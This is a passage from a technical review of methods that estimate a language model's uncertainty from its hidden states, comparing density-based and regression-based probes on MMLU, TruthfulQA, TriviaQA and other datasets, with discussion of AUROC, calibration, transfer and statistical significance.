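| 400 | 0.907 | 0.894 |

Going from 10 labels to 400 raised the AUROC by more than 0.25, while the choice of classifier never changed it by more than 0.015. Unlike in the pattern Ng and Jordan describe, the density method had no clear advantage with very few labels and a small one with 200 or 400. Both methods depend on PLS here, and PLS can hardly find useful directions with 10 labels.

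On GPT-2, the AUROC of centroids rose from 0.60 with five labels to 0.69 with 25 and 0.78 with 200. Cho and colleagues say that 25 labels recover 90% of the full-data AUROC, but the figure is about 70% if you count only the gain over chance (0.5).

The expected crossover does appear when the probe uses the full hidden state. Lee and colleagues found that a probe on three PLS dimensions was better with up to 200 labels, and the full L2 probe was better from 500 labels on. However, these probes differ in complexity and both use labels to find a linear rule, so the result is not clear evidence for density estimators as such.

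### Transfer to other datasets

Both kinds of estimator depend on the mean difference, so both will fail if it points in another direction on a new dataset. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on SciQ (science questions), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and FEVER (checking claims). The average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66 across eight models. Fitting a new probe on each dataset gave 0.61 to 0.96, so the activations did contain the information needed.

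On HaluEval, the probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47, so they tended to rank false answers above true ones. A probe fitted to HaluEval scored about 0.98 or 0.99. The directions for the two datasets were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.08. Lee and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.12 between the mean differences of their three datasets, but 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories. They think the datasets contain different kinds of false statement. Differences in format could also contribute to the low cosines between datasets, since the two halves of TruthfulQA have the same format.

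Training on several datasets and testing on one that was left out worked much better. For the five instruction-tuned models in this test, the average AUROC rose to between 0.73 and 0.91. The three GPT-2 models reached only 0.50 to 0.56. They are smaller and have no instruction tuning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of instruction tuning.

Using fewer dimensions also helped when Cho and colleagues moved a Qwen2-7B probe from TruthfulQA to the other datasets. A five-dimensional version scored 0.64 on SciQ, 0.61 on CommonsenseQA and 0.79 on FEVER, compared with 0.50, 0.47 and 0.69 for the full version. The full version probably learns more that is specific to TruthfulQA.

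### Answers that the model wrote itself

Both studies had the models read supplied answers, but an uncertainty score is normally applied to answers that the model has generated. Lee and colleagues tested generated answers in a small pilot, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered the 817 TruthfulQA questions and 370 of its answers were false. A probe on supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.943. The mean difference from supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.477 when applied to the generated ones. The cosine between the mean differences for supplied and generated answers was −0.095.

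Cho and colleagues saw a smaller drop on CommonsenseQA, where Qwen2-7B only had to choose a letter and grading its answers didn't require a judge. Centroids scored 0.957 on 242 supplied answers and 0.688 on 199 generated ones.

One likely reason is that each question in the supplied-answer data appears with both a true answer and a false one, so its topic and difficulty have almost no effect on the difference between the means. When the model writes its own answer, each question falls in only the right or the wrong group, so the mean difference also includes whatever distinguishes hard questions from easy ones. The covariances of the two groups may differ for the same reason. Perplexity, which measures how unexpected the text is, had an average AUROC of only 0.533 on Lee and colleagues' supplied answers, so the unexpectedness of false answers is a less likely explanation.

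Neither study compared density and regression estimators fitted to generated answers. The algebra still applies to those answers, but the covariances may not be nearly equal, and centroids may not perform as well.

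## A comparison on four language models

In October 2025, Dakhmouche and colleagues tested both kinds of estimator with the same procedure on four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Ministral-8B and SmolLM3-3B. When both used likelihood ratios on the answer token, their AUROCs were almost identical on every model. When both used only the model of correct answers, the density estimator did better.

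### Design

Each prompt contained an MMLU question, its four options and the opening words of a reply, such as "The best answer is", so the next token would be the answer letter. Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B can write out their reasoning before answering, but the researchers switched this off.

Activation methods may work better when the model answers directly. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on two other multiple-choice datasets and found that they generally did worst when the model first had to write one sentence of reasoning. Longer reasoning recovered part of the lost performance. The MMLU results may therefore not carry over to a model that reasons before it answers.

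The researchers fitted the Gaussians and the layer-to-layer regressions on the 99,842 training questions. They used the 14,042 test questions for the elastic-net regression that combines the 100 best features, and for the second regression that adds MSP. In each round of five-fold cross-validation, they trained both regressions on the same 11,200 or so questions and tested them on the other 2,800. The direct probe on raw neurons uses only these two regressions, so the density and layer-to-layer scores were fitted using about ten times as many labelled questions.

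Every method ended in the same elastic-net regression, so the experiment compares three kinds of input to that regression: the activations themselves, their likelihoods, and their likelihoods given the previous layer. It doesn't test a density estimator used without a regression, such as a plain Mahalanobis distance.

### Almost equal AUROCs

These are the AUROCs after combination with MSP, for the answer token and, except for raw neurons, the likelihood ratio:

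| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-8B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 0.8089 | 0.6498 | 0.7905 | 0.7430 |
| Raw neurons | 0.8112 | 0.8289 | 0.7947 | 0.7694 |
| Density | 0.8121 | 0.8289 | 0.7964 | 0.7725 |
| Truncated regression | 0.8124 | 0.8297 | 0.7943 | 0.7723 |
| Bayesian ridge regression | 0.8119 | 0.8291 | 0.7948 | 0.7700 |

The largest difference between density and truncated regression is 0.0021, on Ministral. Out of 1,000 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the density score puts about two more in the right order than truncated regression does. On the other three models, the difference is less than one pair in 1,000.

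This result is unsurprising given the algebra of the two estimators. Density scores can improve on a direct probe only through neurons whose spread differs between correct and incorrect answers. Layer-to-layer regressions can also benefit from differences in how an update depends on the previous state. Neither kind of difference seems to matter much on MMLU, since a direct probe on raw neurons comes within 0.0031 of the density score on all four models, and also with a tenth of the labels.

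### How firm the gains over MSP are

Dakhmouche and colleagues mark the results that are significantly better than MSP. They mark none on Ministral and all four methods in the table on Llama, although the density score's gain is smaller on Llama (0.0032) than on Ministral (0.0059).

The difference comes from the spread between folds. The density score's standard deviation is 0.0016 on Llama and 0.0106 on Ministral. The marks in the tables match a one-sided t-test at the 5% level that treats MSP's AUROC as a fixed number. With five folds, a method passes this test if its average AUROC exceeds MSP's AUROC by roughly one standard deviation.

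This is the wrong test, because MSP's AUROC also varies between folds. A fold with many easy-to-rank questions will probably raise both scores. Comparing the two scores within each fold would remove this shared variation, and might well show that the gain on Ministral is real.

The result on Llama may be less certain than its mark suggests. If 70% of answers are correct, chance alone should make the AUROC on a fold of 2,800 questions vary with a standard deviation of about 0.008. The spread of 0.0016 is much smaller, probably by luck, since five folds give only a rough estimate.

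The possible leak from feature selection would probably inflate all the density and regression estimators by similar amounts and hardly affect the comparison between them. But MSP involves no selection, so the leak would exaggerate its disadvantage. On Llama, where the whole gain is about 0.003, even a small leak could matter.

### The scores before combination with MSP

Combining everything with MSP makes the methods look more alike, because they then share an input. The next table gives the answer-token AUROCs before MSP is added:

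| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-8B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw neurons | 0.8045 | 0.8269 | 0.7888 | 0.7648 |
| Density, likelihood ratio | 0.8074 | 0.8274 | 0.7915 | 0.7687 |
| Truncated regression, likelihood ratio | 0.8070 | 0.8280 | 0.7892 | 0.7674 |
| Density, correct answers only | 0.7983 | 0.8119 | 0.7821 | 0.7660 |
| Truncated regression, correct answers only | 0.7728 | 0.8056 | 0.7636 | 0.7469 |
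| Density, incorrect answers only | 0.8005 | 0.8159 | 0.7857 | 0.7630 |
| Truncated regression, incorrect answers only | 0.7873 | 0.8083 | 0.7796 | 0.7568 |

On Llama, none of these scores reaches MSP's 0.8089. The improvement there depends on combining two scores whose errors differ somewhat. On Ministral, only the density ratio exceeds MSP's 0.7905, by 0.001.

Combining scores can also make the result worse. On Llama, adding MSP to the density score for correct answers gives 0.8071, less than MSP alone. The second regression could have avoided this by giving the density score no weight, but it didn't, perhaps because it minimises the logistic loss rather than the number of wrongly ordered pairs. It also learns its weights on the same answers that trained the density score, and that score performs better on those answers than on new ones.

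Without MSP, the likelihood ratios remain almost tied, but the single-class scores do not. With the model of correct answers, density beats truncated regression by 0.0255 on Llama, 0.0063 on Qwen, 0.0185 on Ministral and 0.0191 on SmolLM3. With the model of incorrect answers, density leads by 0.006 to 0.013. The gap on Qwen is the least certain, because the regression score's standard deviation between folds is also about 0.006.

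### Why conditioning on the previous layer may hurt

Dakhmouche and colleagues do not explain the gap. A likely reason is that the previous layer already contains much of the information about correctness, and the regression subtracts whatever that layer predicts, but this is only an inference.

Suppose one coordinate of the previous hidden state is near 1 on correct answers and near −1 on incorrect ones, and a neuron's next update is half that value plus noise. Updates then average 0.5 on correct answers and −0.5 on incorrect ones. A density model fitted to correct answers assigns a low density to an update of −0.5, because the updates it was fitted to center on 0.5. A regression fitted to the same answers predicts −0.5 when the previous state is −1, so its error is no larger than usual.

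In this extreme case the likelihood ratio would fail too, because the regressions for correct and incorrect answers would be identical. In practice, conditioning probably leaves some difference between the groups, and weakening that difference harms a single-class score more than the likelihood ratio. In the earlier single-neuron example, with means 0.6 standard deviations apart, the likelihood ratio had an AUROC of 0.66 and the single-class score 0.55. Halving the separation lowers these to 0.58 and 0.51, so the ratio loses about half of its advantage over chance and the single-class score loses about three-quarters. Because a single-class score ignores the direction of a deviation, its signal shrinks roughly with the square of the separation. The ratio may make up for its loss by using 100 neurons chosen from a very large pool.

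Other experiments support the premise that earlier layers carry the signal. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained SAPLMA networks on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to three short-answer question sets. The average PRR was 0.63 with hidden states from a middle layer and 0.54 with those from the top layer. The difference was smaller for Gemma-2-9B (0.58 against 0.56). *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.1-8B peak at an AUROC of 0.914 on TruthfulQA, around the fourteenth of 32 layers.

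These results show that the information is available early, but they do not show that conditioning removes it. Changing the number of directions in the truncated regression would test this directly. With no directions, the regression is the density model. If the explanation is right, the single-class AUROC should fall as the number of directions rises towards the 16 that Dakhmouche and colleagues used.

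### The puzzle of the averaged states

All the scores so far come from the answer token. Averaging the hidden states over the question and the answer instead lowered the direct probe's AUROC by 6.5 to 9.6 points across the four models. The density ratio's AUROC fell by at most 0.3 points, and on Qwen it rose slightly. Dakhmouche and colleagues don't explain this difference.

Such a large difference is hard to explain. If averaging dilutes the answer token's information, it should dilute it for every estimator that receives the average. Density scores use layer updates, whereas the direct probe uses hidden states, and density scores can also detect differences in spread. Either property could help, but together they added no more than 0.4 points on the answer token.

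The single-class scores behave even more strangely. With averaged states, the gap between density and regression nearly disappears. So does the difference between fitting to correct answers and fitting to incorrect ones:

| Score, before combination with MSP | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-8B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density, correct answers, averaged | 0.8052 | 0.8256 | 0.7910 | 0.7672 |
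| Density, incorrect answers, averaged | 0.8053 | 0.8257 | 0.7910 | 0.7672 |
| Truncated regression, correct answers, averaged | 0.8049 | 0.8270 | 0.7903 | 0.7643 |
| Raw neurons, averaged | 0.7182 | 0.7313 | 0.7125 | 0.6999 |
| Raw neurons, answer token | 0.8045 | 0.8269 | 0.7888 | 0.7648 |

The first three rows are all within 0.0025 of the last one, the direct probe on the answer token. One possible explanation is that the software fitted the Gaussians to averaged updates but scored the update at the answer token. The answer token's updates might all lie far from the average, on the same side. For example, if they ranged from 2.5 to 3.5 and the Gaussian was centred on 0, the squared distance would rise from 6.25 to 12.25 and order answers exactly as the raw update does. It would make little difference whether the Gaussian was fitted to correct or incorrect answers, because both centres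 would be far from these updates, on the same side.

This is a guess from the pattern of the numbers, and checking the code would settle it. If it is right, the averaged density and regression scores are answer-token scores, and the experiment doesn't show that density estimators tolerate averaging. Fitting a direct probe to the averaged layer updates would be a simpler check. If that probe also scored about 0.80 on Llama, the advantage would come from using updates instead of hidden states.

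### Calibration

The estimators' raw scores are much better calibrated than MSP. Each cell below gives the expected calibration error (ECE) before and after recalibration, for the answer token without MSP. Density and the two regressions use likelihood ratios.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-8B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.124 → 0.022 | 0.258 → 0.013 | 0.093 → 0.024 | 0.196 → 0.021 |
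| Raw neurons | 0.029 → 0.027 | 0.033 → 0.026 | 0.035 → 0.031 | 0.038 → 0.028 |
| Density | 0.025 → 0.021 | 0.028 → 0.027 | 0.028 → 0.025 | 0.030 → 0.023 |
| Truncated regression | 0.031 → 0.028 | 0.029 → 0.025 | 0.030 → 0.026 | 0.036 → 0.026 |
| Bayesian ridge regression | 0.030 → 0.027 | 0.031 → 0.023 | 0.033 → 0.026 | 0.033 → 0.025 |

Logistic regression's advantage before recalibration comes from its training labels. It learns how often answers with given activations are correct, and its test questions come from the same source as its training questions. MSP uses no labels until recalibration, after which its ECE is as low as that of the other methods.

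Among the methods that use training labels, density has the lowest ECE on every model before recalibration. But its lead over the next method is 0.001 to 0.004, and the standard deviations between folds are mostly 0.003 to 0.005. The single-class scores for correct answers are less well calibrated on Llama and Qwen, with ECEs of 0.044 to 0.055 for density and truncated regression. Recalibration lowers these to between 0.022 and 0.028.

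Differences in ECE after recalibration mean little. Even a perfectly calibrated score would have an ECE of about 0.015 to 0.02 on 2,800 questions in ten bins, because the accuracy in each bin varies by chance. A smaller effect of chance may also explain MSP's very low ECE on Qwen. If a score is only weakly related to correctness, its recalibrated values are close to the model's overall accuracy. Most questions then fall into a few large bins, where accuracy varies less by chance.

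### Qwen's weak baseline

MSP has an AUROC of only 0.6498 on Qwen3-8B, so any estimator with access to labels has a lot of room to improve on it. All the answer-token estimators exceed 0.80. Combining the density score with MSP raises the AUROC by an average of 5.4 points over the four models. Without Qwen, the average gain is 1.3 points, most of it from SmolLM3.

Training models to follow instructions could be part of the cause, because it tends to make them overconfident. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared models on MMLU before and after this training. With the chat format, the training raised the ECE from 0.043 to 0.242 for Qwen3's 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.040 to 0.137 for its 30-billion-parameter model. The ECE of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.066 to 0.167. They didn't test Qwen3-8B, and they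 counted the probabilities of all four options, so their figures are not directly comparable with an ECE for the chosen answer.

Overconfidence alone does not change the ranking, but rounding can erase the differences between probabilities close to 1. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, everything above about 0.998 becomes exactly 1, so those answers can no longer be ranked against each other. It is unknown whether this happened here. The prompt is another possible cause, since Qwen was told to put the letter inside a quoted answer field, while the other models answered in plain text. Recomputing MSP in higher precision and with a second prompt would show how much of the 18-point gain on Qwen comes from a bad baseline.

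This weakens the claim of "consistent improvement over state-of-the-art baselines" in Dakhmouche and colleagues' abstract. On Llama, using about 111,000 labelled questions produced a gain of roughly three correctly ordered pairs in every thousand. The comparison between density and regression on Qwen is unaffected, because both outperform MSP by almost the same amount.

MSP also needs no retraining for a new kind of question. When Stacey and colleagues trained the middle-layer network on datasets other than the one used for testing, its PRR on Llama's short answers fell from 0.63 to 0.46. MSP scored 0.57 in both cases. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) reports that the AUROC of hidden-state probes drops by 0.299 when they are moved to a new domain. The MMLU experiment did not test this, because the final regression always trained on questions from the same test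 set.

### Open-ended questions and other density scores

Dakhmouche and colleagues also tested free-text answers to TriviaQA questions, where the sparse direct probe reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90. The results cover only that probe, so they don't show which kind of estimator is better on open-ended questions. They suggest that a simple probe on hidden states remains useful when the answer is longer than one letter.

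AUROCs on TriviaQA are hard to compare between studies because they depend on how each study labels the answers. Srey and colleagues labeled 100 of Qwen3-8B's answers by hand. Labels from a common word-overlap measure matched the human labels on 85% of the answers, and labels from another language model matched on 98%. When Srey and colleagues trained probes on each kind of label and kept the test labels fixed, training on the language model's labels consistently gave the highest AUROC.

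Their main experiment sets a different density score against raw hidden states. They trained linear probes on 19 kinds of input from five models, three of them from the Qwen family, using about 800 training answers from each of seven datasets. The average AUROCs were:

| Input to the linear probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden states averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 |
| Last token's hidden state at the final layer | 0.819 |
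| Mahalanobis distance at each layer | 0.648 |
| MSP | 0.572 |

The raw states again do well, but the density score is about 17 points behind them. Several differences from the per-neuron likelihood ratio could explain this. The density score fits a Gaussian only to correct answers, so it doesn't measure whether an unusual state resembles those of wrong answers. It needs a full covariance matrix for each layer, which is hard to estimate from short answers to 800 questions. It also reduces each layer to a single distance, so the regression on top can reweight layers but not neurons. The per-neuron scores on MMLU used both correct and wrong answers, from over a hundred times as many questions, and the elastic net could select individual neurons.

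The low figure for MSP has a partly different cause. Srey and colleagues averaged the highest token probability over the whole response, and four of their seven datasets required answers in a fixed format such as "Answer: B". The model is nearly certain of the formatting tokens whether or not it knows the answer, so including them probably dilutes the probability of the answer itself.

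## Whether the rankings agree

Density and regression estimators could have equal AUROCs because they rank the answers in the same order, or because they make different mistakes equally often. Someone who plans to discard the most uncertain answers needs to know which. Choosing an estimator for a new model raises the separate question of whether the estimator that did best on one model will also do best on another.

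### How similarly the estimators order answers

Dakhmouche and colleagues report correlations between the scores on Llama-3.1-8B, using likelihood ratios on the answer token. The last column below converts each correlation into the share of answer pairs that two scores put in a different order:

| Scores | Correlation | Pairs in a different order |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated regression and ridge regression | 0.982 | 6% |
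| Density and raw neurons | 0.968 | 8% |
| Raw neurons and either regression | 0.965 | 8% |
| Density and either regression | 0.962 | 9% |
| MSP and density | 0.926 | 12% |
| MSP and raw neurons | 0.920 | 13% |
| MSP and either regression | 0.913–0.914 | 13% |

The conversion assumes that the scores are jointly normal. For any two answers, take the difference between them on each score. The two differences have the same correlation $r$ as the scores themselves, and the scores disagree about the pair when the differences have opposite signs. One can picture the scores as two directions separated by an angle whose cosine is $r$. A random pair falls between them with probability

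$$\frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi}$$

This is 50% for unrelated scores and 0 for identical ones.

Dakhmouche and colleagues don't state which kind of correlation they computed. It was probably Pearson's, the default in most software. If it was Spearman's, which correlates ranks instead of values, density and truncated regression would order 8.4% of pairs differently instead of 8.8%. If it was Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in a different order, a value of 0.962 would mean that only 1.9% of pairs differ.

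They also don't say whether they had already combined the scores with MSP. If they had, all the estimators shared an input, so the correlations overstate how similar the activation scores are by themselves.

They also don't give correlations for the other three models, and the high correlations with MSP can't hold on all of them. On Qwen3-8B, the density score's AUROC is 0.178 higher than MSP's, so the two scores must order at least 17.8% of the pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer differently.

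### How much of the disagreement is noise

Truncated regression and ridge regression are almost the same model here, because the ridge prior barely changes the coefficients. They still order about 6% of pairs differently, probably because small changes in the features alter which neurons get selected. The 6% is therefore a rough noise floor for this procedure.

The share of disagreeing pairs grows roughly with the square root of $1-r$, so small amounts of noise have a large effect on it. Subtracting 6% from 9% therefore doesn't show that only 3% of pairs reflect a real difference between density and regression. The value of $1-r$ is 0.018 for the two regressions and 0.038 for density and truncated regression, so noise of this kind could account for nearly half of the 0.038. Fitting the density score twice, on different samples of questions, and correlating the two versions would give a better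 noise floor.

Density and truncated regression have almost the same AUROC on Llama, even though they rank answers differently. So when they disagree about which of a correct and an incorrect answer is more uncertain, each must rank the pair correctly about half the time.

### The most uncertain answers

A correlation over all answers is high partly because every score separates easy questions from hard ones. Among the most uncertain answers, the scores cover a much narrower range but differ from each other as much as they do over all answers, so the correlation is lower. If density and truncated regression are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.962, the correlation drops to about 0.82 within the tenth of answers that density ranks as most uncertain.

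A user who rejects a tenth of the 14,042 MMLU answers would discard about 1,400. Under the same assumption, a user who switched from density to regression would keep about 19% of the answers they had rejected, or about 270. The share would be about 13% for a switch between the two regressions and 27% for a switch between density and MSP.

Real scores may agree less than this. A logistic regression gives many easy questions a probability close to 1, so the scores are probably far from normal, and a single correlation may be a poor measure of agreement on the most uncertain answers. Measuring the overlap between the two sets of rejected answers at several rejection rates would show the disagreement directly. PRR can't show this overlap, because two different sets of rejected answers can contain the same number of errors.

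### Which estimator wins on each model

The AUROC tables give 24 matched comparisons between density and truncated regression, across four models, two ways of choosing tokens and three kinds of score. Density is ahead in 19 of them before combination with MSP and in 15 after.

| Model | Density ahead, with MSP | Density ahead, without MSP | Density minus regression, with MSP | Density minus regression, without MSP |
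|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | −0.0003 | +0.0004 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | −0.0008 | −0.0006 |
| Ministral-8B | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | +0.0021 | +0.0023 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | +0.0002 | +0.0013 |

The last two columns give the difference in AUROC for the likelihood ratio on the answer token, which is the fairest single comparison. With MSP, regression leads on Llama and Qwen, and density leads on Ministral and SmolLM3. Without MSP, density also leads on Llama. Truncated regression has the highest AUROC of the four activation methods on Llama and Qwen, but the lowest on Ministral, slightly below even raw neurons.

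The count after combination is weak evidence that density is better, because a fair coin gives 15 or more heads in 24 tosses about 15% of the time. The evidence is even weaker because the six comparisons on each model use the same questions and their results tend to be correlated.

Eight of density's 19 wins come from single-class scores on the answer token, where density beats regression on every model. In the other settings, density wins 11 of 16 comparisons. The evidence therefore favours density if one has to use a single-class score, but hardly separates the two methods otherwise.

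### How large a difference has to be

Because the two estimators face the same questions, much of the luck in their AUROCs cancels when one subtracts them. If each AUROC has standard error $s$, and the two AUROCs would have correlation $c$ over repeated samples of questions, the standard error of the difference is

$$s\sqrt{2(1-c)}$$

If 70% of the 14,042 answers are correct, an AUROC of about 0.81 has a standard error of roughly 0.004. The correlation $c$ is unknown, but it should be close to the correlation between the scores, so 0.95 is a reasonable guess. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.0013, so a difference has to reach about 0.0025 to be significant at the 5% level.

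None of the four likelihood-ratio differences is that large. Confirming the 0.0003 lead on Llama would take about a million questions. Ministral is the only doubtful case, because if combination with MSP raises $c$ to 0.98, the standard error falls to 0.0008 and a difference of 0.0021 becomes significant.

Dakhmouche and colleagues report how much each estimator's AUROC varies between folds, but not how much the difference between them varies, so their standard deviations can't settle this. On Ministral, the standard deviations are 0.0106 for density and 0.0096 for truncated regression. If the two AUROCs are perfectly correlated across folds, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.0010, and its average over five folds is 4.7 standard errors from zero. If they vary independently, the standard deviation is 0.0143 and the average is 0.3 standard errors from zero.

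A paired bootstrap would give the answer. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, used one to compare uncertainty scores with a simple count of the tokens in each response:

1. Draw a random sample of responses, with replacement, as large as the original set.
2. Compute both AUROCs on that sample and subtract one from the other.
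3. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If the range excludes zero, the difference is unlikely to be due to the choice of questions. For the MMLU comparison, this test would need only the saved scores and labels for each question. It would not measure the variation from refitting, because the scores stay fixed while the questions change. The disagreement between the two nearly identical regressions suggests that this variation also matters. A stricter test would therefore repeat the feature selection and fitting on each sample.

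### Changing the task matters more than changing the model

The MMLU comparison changed the model but kept the dataset. Agnimo and colleagues changed both. They tested 46 estimators on three older open models, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 2, and on four tasks:

- RAGTruth tests whether a response contains claims that the supplied documents don't support.
- PreciseWikiQA asks short factual questions.
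- LongWiki asks for long factual answers.
- NonExistentRefusal asks about things that don't exist, to see whether the model declines to answer.

Each of the 12 combinations gives a ranking of the estimators by AUROC, and Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. When the model stayed the same and the task changed, tau averaged only 0.09 to 0.13. This means about 44% to 46% of the pairs of estimators switched order between tasks, compared with 50% if the rankings were unrelated.

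The rankings were more stable when the task stayed the same and only the model changed. About 15% of pairs changed places on LongWiki, 17% on PreciseWikiQA, 33% on RAGTruth and 35% on NonExistentRefusal. The four-model comparison on MMLU changes only the model, so it is the easier test. Even if density had won clearly on all four models, it might not win on another task.

None of the 46 estimators is a direct probe or a layer-to-layer regression, so this study can't show which of the two is better. Its estimators also differ from one another much more than those in the MMLU comparison, which could make their rankings change more. But larger gaps between estimators should also be harder to reverse, so the instability is still a reason to be cautious about the rankings.

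### Changing the metric or the labels

The choice of metric affected the rankings less than the choice of task did. Across the 12 combinations, the Spearman correlation between the estimators' rankings by AUROC and by PRR ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. Agreement was weaker for rank-calibration error, which measures whether average answer quality falls steadily as uncertainty rises. For Llama 2 7B on PreciseWikiQA, its correlation was 0.72 in absolute value with the AUROC ranking and 0.60 with the PRR ranking.

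Replacing the language model that graded the answers also changed the rankings little. On the three tasks that needed such a judge, the AUROC rankings under the two judges correlated at 0.906 to 0.995. On LongWiki, though, the judges gave the same label to only 72% of Mistral's responses. Judges can apparently disagree about many individual answers without changing which estimators look good. This may not be true of cruder labels, since Agnimo and colleagues cite 2025 work by Ielanskyi and colleagues in which the choice of correctness measure substantially reordered the methods.

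Whether the rankings for two kinds of error agree can depend on how the errors are measured. RAGTruth's annotators marked two kinds of unsupported text, claims that conflict with the documents and claims that have no basis in them. When Agnimo and colleagues scored estimators by AUROC on whether a response contained each kind, the rankings for the two kinds had a correlation of 0.93 for Mistral, 0.85 for Llama 2 13B and 0.61 for Llama 2 7B. When they instead used PRR and the share of the response that each kind covered, the correlations were −0.56, −0.12 and −0.25, respectively. The five best estimators for one kind included none of the five best for the other.

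Some reversals are probably noise. On LongWiki, Agnimo and colleagues counted a response as an error if its quality score was below a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, maximum sequence probability detected Llama 2 13B's errors slightly better than semantic entropy, a measure of how much sampled answers differ in meaning (AUROC 0.589 against 0.577). With the threshold at 0.7, semantic entropy did much better (0.678 against 0.566). But only 26 of the 1,999 responses passed the higher threshold, so both AUROCs at that threshold are very uncertain.

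### Density scores that rank answers backwards

The bottom of the ranking was more stable than the top. The plain and relative Mahalanobis distances were each among the five worst estimators in 10 of the 12 combinations, and robust density estimation was among them in 7. All three used 1,000 training examples per task and no correctness labels, as in the tests by Vashurin and colleagues, where they also did badly.

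Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a response with unsupported claims may look typical, since the model wrote it the same way as its other responses. This would explain an AUROC near 0.5. On RAGTruth, however, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.27, so it usually ranked faulty responses as less uncertain than sound ones. Reversing the score would give 0.73, higher than the average of any of the 46 estimators on that task.

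Response length is a likely reason. The distance is computed from the average of the hidden states over the whole response. An average over more tokens varies less, so long responses tend to lie closer to the centre of the training data. Long responses also contain more errors. For Llama 2 13B, the share with an unsupported claim rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest. The distance may therefore be measuring length, with longer responses getting smaller distances. Computing its AUROC among responses of similar length would test this.

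The right sign for the distance depends on the model as well as the task. On NonExistentRefusal, the same distance had an AUROC of 0.18 with Llama 2 7B and 0.60 with Llama 2 13B, so reversing the sign everywhere wouldn't fix the estimator.

The study also tested the hybrid method, which averages the Mahalanobis rank with a rank based on token probabilities, here perplexity. Its average AUROC matched that of perplexity alone to two decimal places on all four tasks, even though the distance alone scored very differently. The small training set may explain this too. With 1,000 examples and at least 4,096 coordinates, the Gaussian fits its training examples so closely that almost any new response gets a larger distance than any of them. Nearly every response then gets the highest possible distance rank, which adds the same amount to each score, so perplexity determines the order.

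## Long answers: density scores with a regression on top

### One distance per answer

A multiple-choice answer is a single token, but a summary or a worked solution may have a hundred, and the estimator has to turn them into one score. The usual density method averages the hidden states over the answer and takes the Mahalanobis distance of that average. Vashurin and colleagues tested it on CoQA (questions about a passage), TriviaQA, MMLU and GSM8K. Each cell gives the PRR for Stable LM 2 12B and then for Mistral 7B:

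| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | −0.03, −0.04 | −0.14, −0.14 | −0.02, −0.04 | 0.29, 0.38 |
| Maximum sequence probability | 0.28, 0.33 | 0.56, 0.63 | 0.52, 0.47 | 0.35, 0.47 |
| Perplexity | 0.24, 0.29 | 0.55, 0.64 | 0.41, 0.47 | 0.43, 0.31 |
| Hybrid of distance and probability | 0.24, 0.28 | 0.55, 0.64 | 0.41, 0.47 | 0.50, 0.48 |

The distance is useful only on GSM8K, perhaps because worked solutions follow a fixed pattern and one that goes wrong departs from it. On summaries and translations, its PRR is between −0.05 and 0.10. The hybrid's PRR is within 0.01 of perplexity's on the first three tasks, so the distance adds almost nothing there.

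In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) found the same failure on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. In most cases, the PRR of the averaged-state methods was close to zero or negative. Taking the average from a middle layer instead of the last one didn't help. They then computed distances before averaging instead of after.

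### Scoring every token

The new method computes a Mahalanobis distance for each generated token at each layer, and then averages the distances over the answer's $T$ tokens. If the mean and covariance are the same in both cases, one can write down exactly what this adds. With $\bar h$ for the average hidden state,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\text{MD}(h_t) = \text{MD}(\bar h) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(h_t-\bar h)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h_t-\bar h)$$

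The last term measures how much the tokens differ from one another. The distance of the average leaves this out, so two tokens far from the mean on opposite sides can cancel out and give a small distance.

A single wrong name in a long answer can raise the average of the token distances much more than it raises the distance of the averaged hidden state. Suppose one token in a hundred is so unusual that its squared distance is 10,000 above normal. That raises the average of the squared distances by 100. Averaging the hidden states first shrinks the token's displacement to a hundredth, so the squared distance grows by only about 1.

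Averaging the token distances, instead of taking the distance of the average, should also weaken the old score's tendency to rate long answers as safe. If tokens were independent draws from a Gaussian with 4,096 coordinates, the distance of the average would be about 410 for a ten-token answer and 41 for a hundred-token one, while the average of the token distances would be about 4,096 for both. Real tokens are not independent, so the effect of length may not disappear completely.

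Long answers also provide more data for estimating the covariance matrix. Two thousand summaries of up to 56 tokens give up to 112,000 token states, although neighbouring tokens carry overlapping information. The gain is much smaller for MMLU, because Vazhentsev and colleagues limited its answers to three tokens.

### Fitting only to good answers

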